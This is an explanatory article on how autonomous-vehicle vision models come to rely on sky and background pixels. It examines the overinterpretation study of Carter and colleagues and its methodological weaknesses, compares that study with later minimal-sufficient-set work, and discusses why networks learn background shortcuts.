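# Reliance on sky and background pixels in the vision systems of autonomous vehicles, and how to test for it before deployment

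## What does it mean for a driving system to rely on background pixels?

A vision system relies on the background when its output for an object depends on pixels that belong to something else, such as the sky behind a traffic light or the trees beside a road sign. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) blanked out most of a picture of a traffic light, leaving only patches of sky. An image classifier still labelled the picture "traffic light" with at least 90% confidence. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and was not built for driving, but Carter and colleagues warned that driving systems that may depend on such models need careful checks for the same flaw.

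Background here means every pixel outside the object in question: sky, road and buildings, and other objects too.

### What a vision model puts out

Most camera software in a car performs one of three tasks. Image classification assigns one label to a whole picture. Object detection draws a box round each object and gives it a class and a score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with a class such as road, vehicle, pedestrian or sky. Background reliance looks different in each task. A classifier's output carries no location, so a correct "traffic light" label doesn't show whether the model used the lamps or the sky above them. A detector has to place a box, which ties its output more closely to the object, though pixels outside the box can still raise or lower the score. In segmentation, the pixels that form an object's background, such as sky, also have to be labelled correctly.

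A confidence score is the number that a model attaches to its answer. In a typical classifier, the last layer computes one raw score per class, and a fixed formula turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Carter and colleagues write f_c(x) for the resulting score of class c on image x; in the traffic-light case, it stayed at 0.9 or above after the masking. Although the score looks like a probability, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. The score is also relative to the other classes on the classifier's list, so if the list has no entry for "none of these", even a picture of empty sky gets one of the labels.

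Detectors include "background" among their possible outputs. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined a traffic-light detector that checks for small objects at 45 × 80 positions in every image. It can classify each position as background, and it reports only the candidates whose scores pass a cutoff.

### The route of a traffic sign through the vehicle

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules that works roughly as follows. Sensors record the surroundings, and a localisation module works out where the vehicle is on a map. Perception finds objects and drivable space, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and braking.

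To read traffic signs, a driving system first uses a detector to search the whole camera frame and put a box round anything that looks like a sign. Software crops the image to that box, and a classifier identifies the sign from the crop. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that twenty sightings of one sign count as one sign. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a recognised sign as a constraint on driving, and so as the link between camera images and the rules of the road.

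The order of the steps varies. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline from the chip maker Qualcomm that tracks signs before cropping them. Its detector combines camera images with data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, and detects signs up to 200 metres away, where a sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. Other models then use crops from the tracked boxes to estimate how much of each sign is hidden and whether it is legible. A relevance filter compares each sign's position with lane geometry from a map and drops signs that stand on a side road, face the other way or are more than 100 metres ahead. At 30 metres per second, a car has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres ahead. Only the signs that pass the filter reach the motion planner.

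A crop removes most of the scene but leaves some background. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is a public set of more than 50,000 sign crops. Its host, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, says each crop keeps a 10% border around the sign, at least five pixels wide, for edge-based methods. The smallest signs in the set measure 15 by 15 pixels. Adding five pixels on every side makes the crop 25 by 25, so 400 of its 625 pixels lie outside the sign's bounding box. Round and triangular signs leave more background in the corners of the box.

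People don't need that border to name a sign. Drivers have plenty of context in traffic, but Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues note in *Man vs. Computer*, the paper that presents the benchmark's results, that people can name a sign from the clipped image alone. A classifier that draws on the surroundings to name a sign is therefore using something the task does not require. The relevance filter does need the surroundings, because a speed limit sign on an adjacent frontage road is real but applies only to traffic on that road.

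Detectors process the whole image rather than a narrow crop around a sign. The companion dataset, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has 900 full images with zero to six signs in each, so a detector trained on it can learn from the entire street scene. Some designs also skip the separate crop for classification. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) builds on a single network that locates and classifies signs in one pass over the image. This avoids duplicate computation, but it also means that no crop limits which pixels the network can use to classify a sign.

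End-to-end driving models drop most of the hand-overs between components. A single network takes in camera images, and in some designs radar, laser or map data, and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network together, commonly by having it imitate human drivers first and then refining it with rewards for safe behaviour. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also describes intermediate, more structured systems, called "modular end-to-end".

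An engineer can test a detector for background reliance by masking the sky in its input and checking how the score for "traffic light" changes. A pure end-to-end model may not produce labels for signs or lights at all, so the engineer has to check how its steering and braking change, or look inside the network.

### Scenery, neighbouring objects and position

Scenery, meaning the sky, trees, walls and road surface around an object, is the simplest form of background. It can carry a lot of information about the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on backgrounds chose the right category about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Road signs also have typical scenery. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) sorted German signs by their most probable surroundings under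 the traffic code, matching wildlife warnings with country roads and warnings about children with towns.

The background also includes any object other than the one the model has to recognise. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, gives the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality image, which is hard to identify on its own but is probably a keyboard if it is in front of a monitor and next to a mouse. The review also shows a street scene in which the vehicle, the person and the road are each nearly undetectable alone but make sense together. Background is therefore often useful evidence, particularly for small objects whose own pixels show little. But the review also lists objects outside their usual surroundings among the persistent difficulties of detection.

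A network can use an object's position in the image as a cue even when the surrounding pixels are blank. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling stars from moons, in which the shape's position correlated with its category. A standard network learned to sort the images by position, while people sort them by shape.

Some effects of position come from the network's design rather than from patterns in the data. The traffic-light detector in *Mind the Pad* found a small, visible light in one frame but missed it in the next, after the car had moved forward and the light had shifted slightly in the image. The detector gave a visible light inside one horizontal band a score of 7%, far below its cutoff. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the whole scene up or down, the score recovered. They traced the fault to padding, the border of zeros that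 many networks add at each layer to keep the image size constant. Uneven padding had left line-shaped traces that pushed the score towards "background" in that band, and switching to a different padding method made lights there detectable again. A tester who saw only the missed light could easily have blamed the scenery or a shortage of training images with lights at that height.

### When the link is spurious

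These background cues become a problem when their correlation with the label is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where the vehicle drives. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target label to a feature outside the subset of input features relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a "shortcut" when it bases its decision on such a feature.

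According to the survey, some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from the way people gathered the data. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and wildlife signs stand beside woods. But if every waterbird photograph carries one photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the label only in that collection. More careful sampling can remove the signature problem, but a perfect sample of German roads would still show wildlife signs among trees.

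The definition depends on the word "intended", and somebody has to decide what the intention is. If the task were to name a bird's habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. Sielemann and colleagues concede that in real data it is debatable whether a correlation is spurious or legitimate. For driving, the intention is at least fairly clear in the cases that matter most, such as recognizing a red light regardless of what is behind it.

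### Missed objects and phantom objects

Reliance on the background can produce two errors. In a missed detection, or false negative, the system fails to report a real object because its setting is unusual. For instance, it might miss a traffic light in front of a dark wall if the training images mostly showed lights against the sky. In a false detection, or false positive, the setting leads the system to report an object that is not there. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a plain-language account of the work by Carter and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a stop-sign recogniser whose decisions depend on pixels showing a tree branch. The car might then stop where it should not. A classifier that mislabels a real sign makes both errors at once, because it misses the true class and reports one that is not there.

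Engineers count the two errors separately. Recall is the share of real objects the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. On a deliberately difficult part of the Qualcomm data, Lazar and colleagues measured a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.66 for their sign detector on single frames. Tracking across frames raised the figures to 0.74 and 0.71. Their headline result, a miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences, counts only missed signs, not phantom ones. None of these figures measures how many errors the background caused.

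Changing the score cutoff for detections does not remove the system's reliance on the background. Lowering it recovers some real objects in unusual places but lets in more false detections in typical places, and raising it does the reverse. If the background raises scores on one street and lowers them on another, no single cutoff suits both.

### Why a good test score can hide it

Developers usually judge a model on images they kept out of training (the held-out test set). In most cases they collect all the images first and then split them at random, so the test images share whatever regularities the training images have. In the stars and moons example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a model could use shape or location to classify the images. It could also count white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules work on both the training set and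 the test set, so scores on images from that source can't show which rule a model uses. Testing on stars and moons of random sizes would reveal whether it was counting pixels.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 traffic lights in a dataset hang against open sky and the other five hang in front of buildings. If the dataset is split randomly into training and test halves, both will have about the same mix. A detector that finds every light with sky behind it and none of the others will score about 95% recall on the test half, and its misses will look like ordinary hard images. In a district where half the lights hang against sky and half in front of buildings, the same detector's recall will fall to 50%.

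Carefully splitting the data into training and test sets only partly solves the problem. Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car approached it, and put all 30 into the same subset to keep the subsets independent. This stops a classifier from scoring well by memorising the wall behind a particular sign. But every image came from about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany, recorded with one type of camera in March, October and November 2010, so any pattern that runs through all ten hours appears in both the training and test sets.

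When test images have the same kinds of backgrounds as the training images, a network that relies on those backgrounds can even score slightly higher than one that relies on them less, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. Sielemann and colleagues rendered artificial sign images, some with each sign in its usual scenery and some with the scenery shuffled. On test images with the usual scenery, networks trained on the usual scenery beat those trained on shuffled scenery every time, though by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most, on accuracies above 99%.

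Testing a vision system on data from other places can reveal a weakness, but not its cause. Lazar and colleagues trained a sign detector on a public dataset from 14 European countries, where it reached an average precision of 0.55 (a summary score for detectors, with a maximum of 1). On Qualcomm's own data, collected in more than 60 countries with an identical sensor configuration, the same detector scored 0.38. They attribute the drop to a difference in the data. Unfamiliar sign designs could explain it just as well as unfamiliar surroundings, and the comparison does not separate the two.

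Background reliance also differs from the better-known problems of overfitting, sensor noise and adversarial attacks. Overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training images too closely, lowers the score on a held-out test set, but background reliance may not lower that score. It can occur in clean images, without the corruption that sensor noise causes. It also doesn't require anyone to alter the image or the scene on purpose, as an adversarial attack does. The patches of sky that were enough to produce the label "traffic light" were unaltered pixels from an ordinary photograph.

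## What did the overinterpretation study find, and does its method hold up?

The sky result came from a search for the fewest pixels that keep a classifier confident. Carter and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, call such a group of pixels a sufficient input subset, or SIS. For an image x that the network assigns to class c, let x_S be the image with every pixel masked except those in a set S. The set is sufficient if the network's confidence in c stays at or above a threshold τ chosen in advance, so that f_c(x_S) ≥ τ. It is an SIS if it is also minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be sufficient.

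The researchers use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in a region where people see nothing relevant to that class. They masked each pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images in the dataset, which they presumed would give the network the least information.

### How the search finds a minimal set

No computer can try every combination of pixels, so the search removes them one at a time, using a procedure called backward selection that the same four researchers had published in 2019. It starts with the whole image, masks each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently removes the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, then restores them, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels form the SIS.

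The search takes on the order of p² runs of the network for an image with p pixels. That is feasible for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes such as ship, bird and airplane. But an ImageNet picture prepared for Inception v3, the network used in the sky example, has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, and Carter and colleagues estimate that a single search would need about four billion runs.

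They therefore wrote a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which estimates for every pixel how the confidence would change if that pixel moved towards the mask value. The program removes the 100 pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, so an ImageNet picture takes about 900 steps. Because the gradient is only an estimate, the final set may be larger than the one a full search would find. It is still sufficient, because the program runs the masked image through the network and checks the confidence before accepting the set.

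### How little of each image the networks needed

Carter and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, on CIFAR-10. At τ = 0.99, the average SIS covered between 2.2 and 2.5% of the image, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels. The researchers also reduced every test image to the 5% of pixels, about 51, that backward selection kept longest. The networks classified these reduced images about as accurately as the full ones, and with slightly higher confidence on average.

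Carter and colleagues also asked four people to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images with most pixels masked. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. Guessing would give 10%, and people who see the whole image score roughly 94%. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because backward selection chose pixels to keep a network confident rather than a person. It is still good evidence that the networks could classify images from pixels in which people recognise very little.

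On ImageNet, with τ at 0.9, Inception v3 needed 9.14% of the image on average. It needed 1.1% for bearskin hats, 27.7% for trolleybuses and 40.0% for English foxhounds. In one image labelled "pizza", the remaining pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. In one labelled "giant panda", they included bamboo. Across a random sample of 1,000 images, the pixels clustered along the image borders, although the objects usually sit near the centre. The researchers concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

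The researchers described the ImageNet remnants as nonsensical based on their own judgement, without showing them to other people. But a person who saw only bamboo and had to pick an animal might well say panda.

On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller SISs than correctly classified ones at every threshold. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should have made their SISs larger, because fewer pixels can be masked before the score falls below τ. Carter and colleagues inferred that decisions based on very few pixels may be wrong more often. They therefore used a larger SIS as their sign of improvement when they tried to reduce overinterpretation by averaging several networks or randomly dropping input pixels.

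### What supports the sky claim

The evidence about traffic lights and street signs is much narrower than the evidence about CIFAR-10, because it consists only of example images. In those labelled "traffic light" and "street sign", the pixels that kept Inception v3 at 90% confidence were in the sky. Carter and colleagues report the size of the SIS for each ImageNet class but not its location, so their results don't show how often a traffic light's SIS falls on the sky. They didn't test any detectors, driving datasets or vehicles.

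The researchers conclude from these examples only that driving systems need checking. MIT EECS goes further in its account of the study, saying that the network recognised both kinds of object by details such as the background or the look of the sky, "irrespective of what else was in the image". The experiment can't show that, because the researchers had masked everything outside the SIS in the images that produced the result. They do not report the reverse test of masking only the sky and leaving the traffic light in view.

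### Sufficient does not mean necessary

A toy classifier shows why the reverse test matters. Suppose an image has four parts, and each visible part adds a fixed amount to the score for "traffic sign": 3 for the sign, 3 for the sky, 1 for the pole and 0 for the road. The confidence is sigmoid(score − 1), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The confidence threshold is 0.85.

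| Visible parts | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, sky, pole and road | 7 | 0.998 |
| Sign and sky | 6 | 0.993 |
| Sign, pole and road (sky masked) | 4 | 0.95 |
| Sky alone | 3 | 0.88 |
| Sign alone | 3 | 0.88 |
| Pole and road | 1 | 0.50 |

This classifier can recognise a traffic sign from either the sky alone or the sign alone. With the sky masked, its confidence is still 0.95, so it would also do well on a sign in front of a brick wall. A report that it recognises the sign from nothing but sky would be true, but would leave this out.

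Backward selection removes the road first, because masking it doesn't lower the confidence, and then the pole. That leaves the sign and the sky, and masking either one lowers the confidence to exactly 0.88. The program has to break the tie by some rule, such as removing whichever comes first in its list, and the one it keeps becomes the SIS. If the sky added 3.01 instead of 3, there would be no tie, and the search would return the sky on every image like this one, even though the classifier would have hardly changed and still wouldn't need the sky.

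The threshold also affects the answer. At 0.9, neither the sign nor the sky is enough alone, and the search returns both.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define sufficiency and necessity separately. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still predicts the original class when only that set is visible. It is necessary if the prediction changes when that set is masked and everything else stays visible. They also require both kinds of set to be minimal. In the toy case, with 0.85 as the threshold for keeping the original class, the sky is sufficient but not necessary, and the smallest necessary set is the sign and the sky together.

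Real images can also have several sufficient sets. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a bus in which either the area round the rear tyre or a separate set made up mostly of the front tyre is enough to get the label "bus". Batched Gradient SIS can return several non-overlapping sets for one image, but Carter and colleagues computed only one per image. A second search on the traffic light, with the sky pixels excluded, might have found that the lamps were sufficient as well. Anyone who follows MIT EECS's suggestion of validating a stop-sign recogniser by its smallest sufficient subset would need to run a second search of this kind.

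Work by Kelly and Chockler gives a further reason to doubt the phrase "irrespective of what else was in the image". They show that even when some pixels are enough to produce a label, adding more pixels from the same photograph can change it. In a picture of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for a ResNet50 network to produce the label "ladybug". When they unmasked no more than 20 further pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole picture visible, it was "ladybug" again. So a patch of sky that produces "traffic light" on an otherwise blank image may not do so once a building or a lorry is in view.

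### Masked images are unlike anything in the training data

Inception v3 was trained on whole photographs, not on images in which nine tenths of the pixels have the same value, so its predictions on such images may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary ones. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this problem missingness bias, in which blanking out pixels biases the predictions of convolutional networks because the blank area is itself an input. The appendix to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes masked images that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes.

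In the sky example, the mask itself may have contributed to the prediction. A large area of uniform colour resembles a clear sky, and the patches of real sky may not have been enough to reach 90% confidence without it. This conjecture would be easy to test by filling the masked area with different colours or textures and checking whether the model still predicts "traffic light".

Vision transformers offer a way around the problem. They cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a set, so a researcher can leave some out instead of painting over them. In the 2025 appendix, transformers with the masked patches left out still classified the same images correctly. The method has lower resolution, because it can drop whole patches but not single pixels. Carter and colleagues applied Batched Gradient SIS to one vision transformer and show an example image in which it too seems to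 overinterpret, but they give no averages for that model.

A related objection is that networks are often overconfident, and an inflated score of 0.99 would make the sufficient input subsets (SIS) look too small. Carter and colleagues checked this by rescaling the outputs of their CIFAR-10 networks so that the confidence scores better matched the actual accuracy. The average SIS grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18, which is still far too little for a person to classify the image. The third network, VGG16, reached 99% confidence on only 23 images after rescaling.

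### Does retraining on the leftover pixels answer the objections?

Carter and colleagues answered such doubts mainly by training new networks on the leftover pixels alone. Masked test images are like the ones these networks were trained on, so if the networks do well on them, the team argued, the leftover pixels must contain a real statistical signal that holds across the whole dataset. For comparison, they also trained networks on the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 5% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

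| Network and dataset | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Random pixels, original network | Selected pixels, retrained | Random pixels, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
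| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

The original networks' high accuracy on the selected pixels is less surprising than it looks, because backward selection keeps the pixels that support the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If 5% of the pixels is enough to preserve its predictions, a network that classified 92.5% of the full images correctly will also classify about 92.5% of the reduced images correctly. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, even 10% of the pixels was not enough to preserve the network's predictions.

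The retrained networks should be a more independent test, but Carter and colleagues did not address one objection. The program that selects the pixels has access to the full image and to the first network's prediction, so the positions of the pixels it keeps may reveal that prediction, whatever the pixels contain.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They examined a method in which one network selects the important pixels of a handwritten digit and a second network, trained alongside it, identifies the digit from those pixels. With only one pixel per image, the second network reached 96% accuracy, even though a single pixel is not enough for a person to read a digit. The first network had recognised the digit and selected a pixel in a position that the second had learned to associate with it, so the position worked as a code.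 Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining a classifier on masked images does not remove the problem, because the new classifier can learn the code too.

Masks can form a code for the class even when, as in backward selection, no jointly trained second network encourages one. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied attribution methods, which score each pixel's contribution to a prediction. They trained a network only on the black-and-white masks that these methods produced on CIFAR-10, with no image content. It named the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also found that filling masked pixels with a fixed average value, as Carter and colleagues did, hardly hides the pattern, since a small network could identify the filled pixels almost perfectly.

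To address this, Rong and colleagues' evaluation method, ROAD, fills each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They did not test backward selection, so we can't assume their 80% figure applies to the SIS results.

However, Carter and colleagues' own tables contain a hint of leakage. To show that the selected pixels were not peculiar to one network, they trained each type of network on pixels that another type had selected. ResNet20, the weakest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, had 92.5% accuracy on full images but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. In all six pairings, the new network's accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of the selecting network's accuracy on the same pixels. The most likely explanation is that the selection passed on the selecting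 network's answer through the pixels' positions, their colours or both.

Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network predicted rather than the true class, so that the selection would not leak the correct label on images the network got wrong. But on CIFAR-10 the network predicts the true class more than nine times out of ten, so a selection that encodes the predicted class usually encodes the true class too.

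Random positions can't encode a prediction, so retraining on randomly chosen pixels is a clean test. It gave about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93 to 95% for selected pixels. The gap shows that selection matters, but not how much of the gain comes from what the selected pixels contain and how much from where they are. Carter and colleagues don't report training a network on the SIS masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with attribution masks, or training on random subsets and testing on selected ones, which is close to what Jethani and colleagues recommend. Either experiment would separate the two effects.

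On ImageNet, random pixels worked nearly as well as selected ones. Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels and 71.4% with a selected tenth. When the correct class only had to be among the network's first five answers, the random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found something similar on photographs of 200 bird species. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network was still right 62% of the time, but when they removed a single block covering 90% of the image, accuracy fell to 5%. Pixels scattered over an image form a coarse copy of the whole image, including the object. A network's ability to learn from a tenth of the pixels in an ImageNet picture is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything spurious.

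The last reply concerns transfer between trained networks. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's selected CIFAR-10 pixels to other networks without retraining them, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 26 and 29%, even for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values. They concluded that many rules fit the data equally well and that each network learns its own. The sky example may therefore not apply to other models. Even if a patch of sky is enough for one trained copy of Inception v3, it may not be enough for a second copy trained on the same photographs.

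These objections don't change the basic observation that Inception v3 assigned at least 90% confidence to "traffic light" when only sky pixels were left. That result holds regardless of what the retrained networks learned.

### How much does the search itself decide?

In the toy case, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined whether the sign or the sky was selected. Something similar happened in the real study. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images, which made the network appear to rely on the lowest rows. Carter and colleagues suspected that their tie-breaking method was the cause. They added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs, just enough to break ties at random, and repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. The selected pixels then lay mostly near the centre.

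A second check raises more doubt about the ImageNet results. The researchers also ran Batched Gradient SIS on CIFAR-10, removing one pixel at a time, and compared it with the original search. The gradient version selected pixels near the edges, but the original did not. The researchers respond that both versions return valid sufficient sets, because the program confirms each one with the network, and that people cannot make sense of either version's sets.

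That answer defends the claim that small, meaningless-looking sets are sufficient, but not the claim that Inception v3 relies heavily on the borders of ImageNet pictures. The original search is too slow for images that large, so the ImageNet border pattern comes from the gradient version, which produced an edge pattern of its own on CIFAR-10. The published results don't show how much of the ImageNet pattern comes from the model and how much from the search method. The same uncertainty may apply to the sky examples, since they come from the same program and the sky in a street photograph often reaches the upper border.

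In its early steps on ImageNet, the gradient search often removed the most salient pixels, those to which the network's output was most sensitive. The researchers note that these pixels were evidently not needed to keep the confidence high. But a search that removes such pixels first will tend to end with a set of other pixels, even if the removed ones would also have been sufficient.

### A second tool gives different answers

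In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for minimal sufficient sets in 15 image classifiers using a different program, ReX, developed at King's College London. ReX divides an image at random into four areas, masks them in every combination, and records which combinations still give the original class. It subdivides the areas that preserved the class and tests again, down to pieces of about ten pixels. After 20 rounds from different random starts, every pixel has a responsibility score. ReX then starts with a blank image and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier ranks the original class first.

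For Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues found that the average set made up about 24% of the image, more than two and a half times the 9.1% that Carter and colleagues had reported.

| | Batched Gradient SIS | ReX |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Removes scattered pixels from the full image | Tests random blocks, then uncovers pixels on a blank image |
| Information used | The network's gradients | Only the network's outputs |
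| When a set is sufficient | The class keeps at least 90% confidence | The class ranks first, at any confidence |
| Images | Those with at least 90% confidence at the start | 1,000 chosen at random |
| Average set for Inception v3 | 9.1% | About 24% |

The difference in criterion should have made ReX's sets smaller, because a class can rank first among 1,000 more easily than it can reach 90% confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a photograph of a washbasin, ReX accepted a tiny set of pixels on which the network's confidence was 4%, down from 60% on the full picture. The mask value can't explain much either, since both programs set masked pixels to zero after preprocessing the image, and zero at that stage is usually the dataset average.

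The search method is a more likely cause. Batched Gradient SIS uses the network's gradients to pick single pixels from anywhere in the image, so it can find scattered combinations that happen to keep the score high. ReX starts by covering large blocks. If a network handles such images badly, few combinations pass and the final set is large. Kelly and colleagues interpret the size of Inception's sets as a sign that these networks handle heavily masked images worse than others do. The choice of images adds to the gap, because Carter and colleagues used only images that Inception v3 had classified with at least 90% confidence, fewer than half of the validation set. The two groups also took their Inception v3 from different software libraries, so they may have tested different trained copies. No one has run both programs on the same copy and the same images, which would show how much each factor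 contributes.

The two studies also disagree about errors. Carter and colleagues found smaller minimal sets for misclassified images, while Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by 2.6% of the image area after allowing for differences between models. The difference in criteria may well explain this. A threshold of 0.99 admits only errors made with very high confidence, which may come from a few pixels that strongly trigger the wrong class. ReX also counts errors made with lower confidence. In those, the right class is presumably a close rival, so more of the image is needed to put the wrong one ahead. The datasets differ too, since Carter and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 and Kelly and colleagues mainly on ImageNet. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, the size of the minimal set is a poor warning sign for mistakes.

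The most important disagreement for driving is about where the sets lie. Kelly and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that ReX's sets are "almost always inside, or overlapping" an outline of the object drawn by a person. A set overlaps an outline even if only a few of its pixels fall inside, so the sets could still contain a lot of background. Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each ReX set lay inside the object on VOC2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The average was 64% for a ResNet50, 63% for a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and 55% for a vision transformer, so 36% to 45% of the average set lay outside the object. Carter and colleagues give no such percentage for their ImageNet sets, so their examples and border map cannot be compared directly with these figures.

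### Do newer models behave the same way?

Much larger networks have overtaken Inception v3 since 2015, when it came out, and Kelly and colleagues tested several of them in versions available by February 2024. EVA Giant, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, needed only 5.4% of the image on average, and the ConvNeXt model that needed least used 5.0%. The older ResNet-152 models needed 13 to 14%. Small sufficient sets therefore aren't limited to one old network or to gradient-based search. Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that they may have overfitted, but they also treat the ability to classify a heavily masked image as a kind of robustness, and set size alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

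As in the earlier study, different networks relied on different parts of the same picture. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between the pixel sets used by their best models on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), and found values between 0.14 and 0.30. For a photograph of a seashell, the sets used by one ResNet-152 and another model they tested had no pixels in common.

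Kelly and Chockler, who also used ReX, measured how much of what a network uses falls outside a sufficient set. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4% of the image was enough to reproduce the original class. They needed about 53% to reproduce the original confidence as well and to ensure that masking those pixels changed the class. So in most images, the pixels sufficient for the label are a small part of what determines the network's output.

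These later studies all used general photographs, as Carter and colleagues did. They confirm that image classifiers can identify an object from a small fraction of a picture, but they were not designed to test whether a network can identify a traffic light from the sky alone, or whether it still recognises the light when the sky is removed.

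## Why do networks learn to use the background, and when does it help?

A network comes to use the background because doing so reduces its errors on the training images. The reasons begin with the data, where objects and places occur together. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured this for the 80 object categories of COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often categories i and j share an image with how often they would by chance:

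NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

The value approaches −1 for categories that rarely appear together, is 0 for unrelated categories, and is 1 for categories that always appear together. Toasters score high with microwaves and low with cars. None of the 117,266 training images shows a toaster with a giraffe. Road scenes are at least as regular, since cars are found on roads and the traffic code determines where many signs go.

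### Large, simple cues come first

Background also fills most of a road image. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) point out in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* that in Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, surfaces such as road and pavement cover far more pixels than vehicles and people do. They argue that a network learns the road sooner than the vehicles because the road's colour and shape are simple and nearly constant. They did not measure when a network learns each, but other experiments and theory support the idea.

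In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When both colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was large enough, the network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even when the square was more predictive. By this measure, a distant sign of 10 by 10 pixels is much less available to a network than its surroundings.

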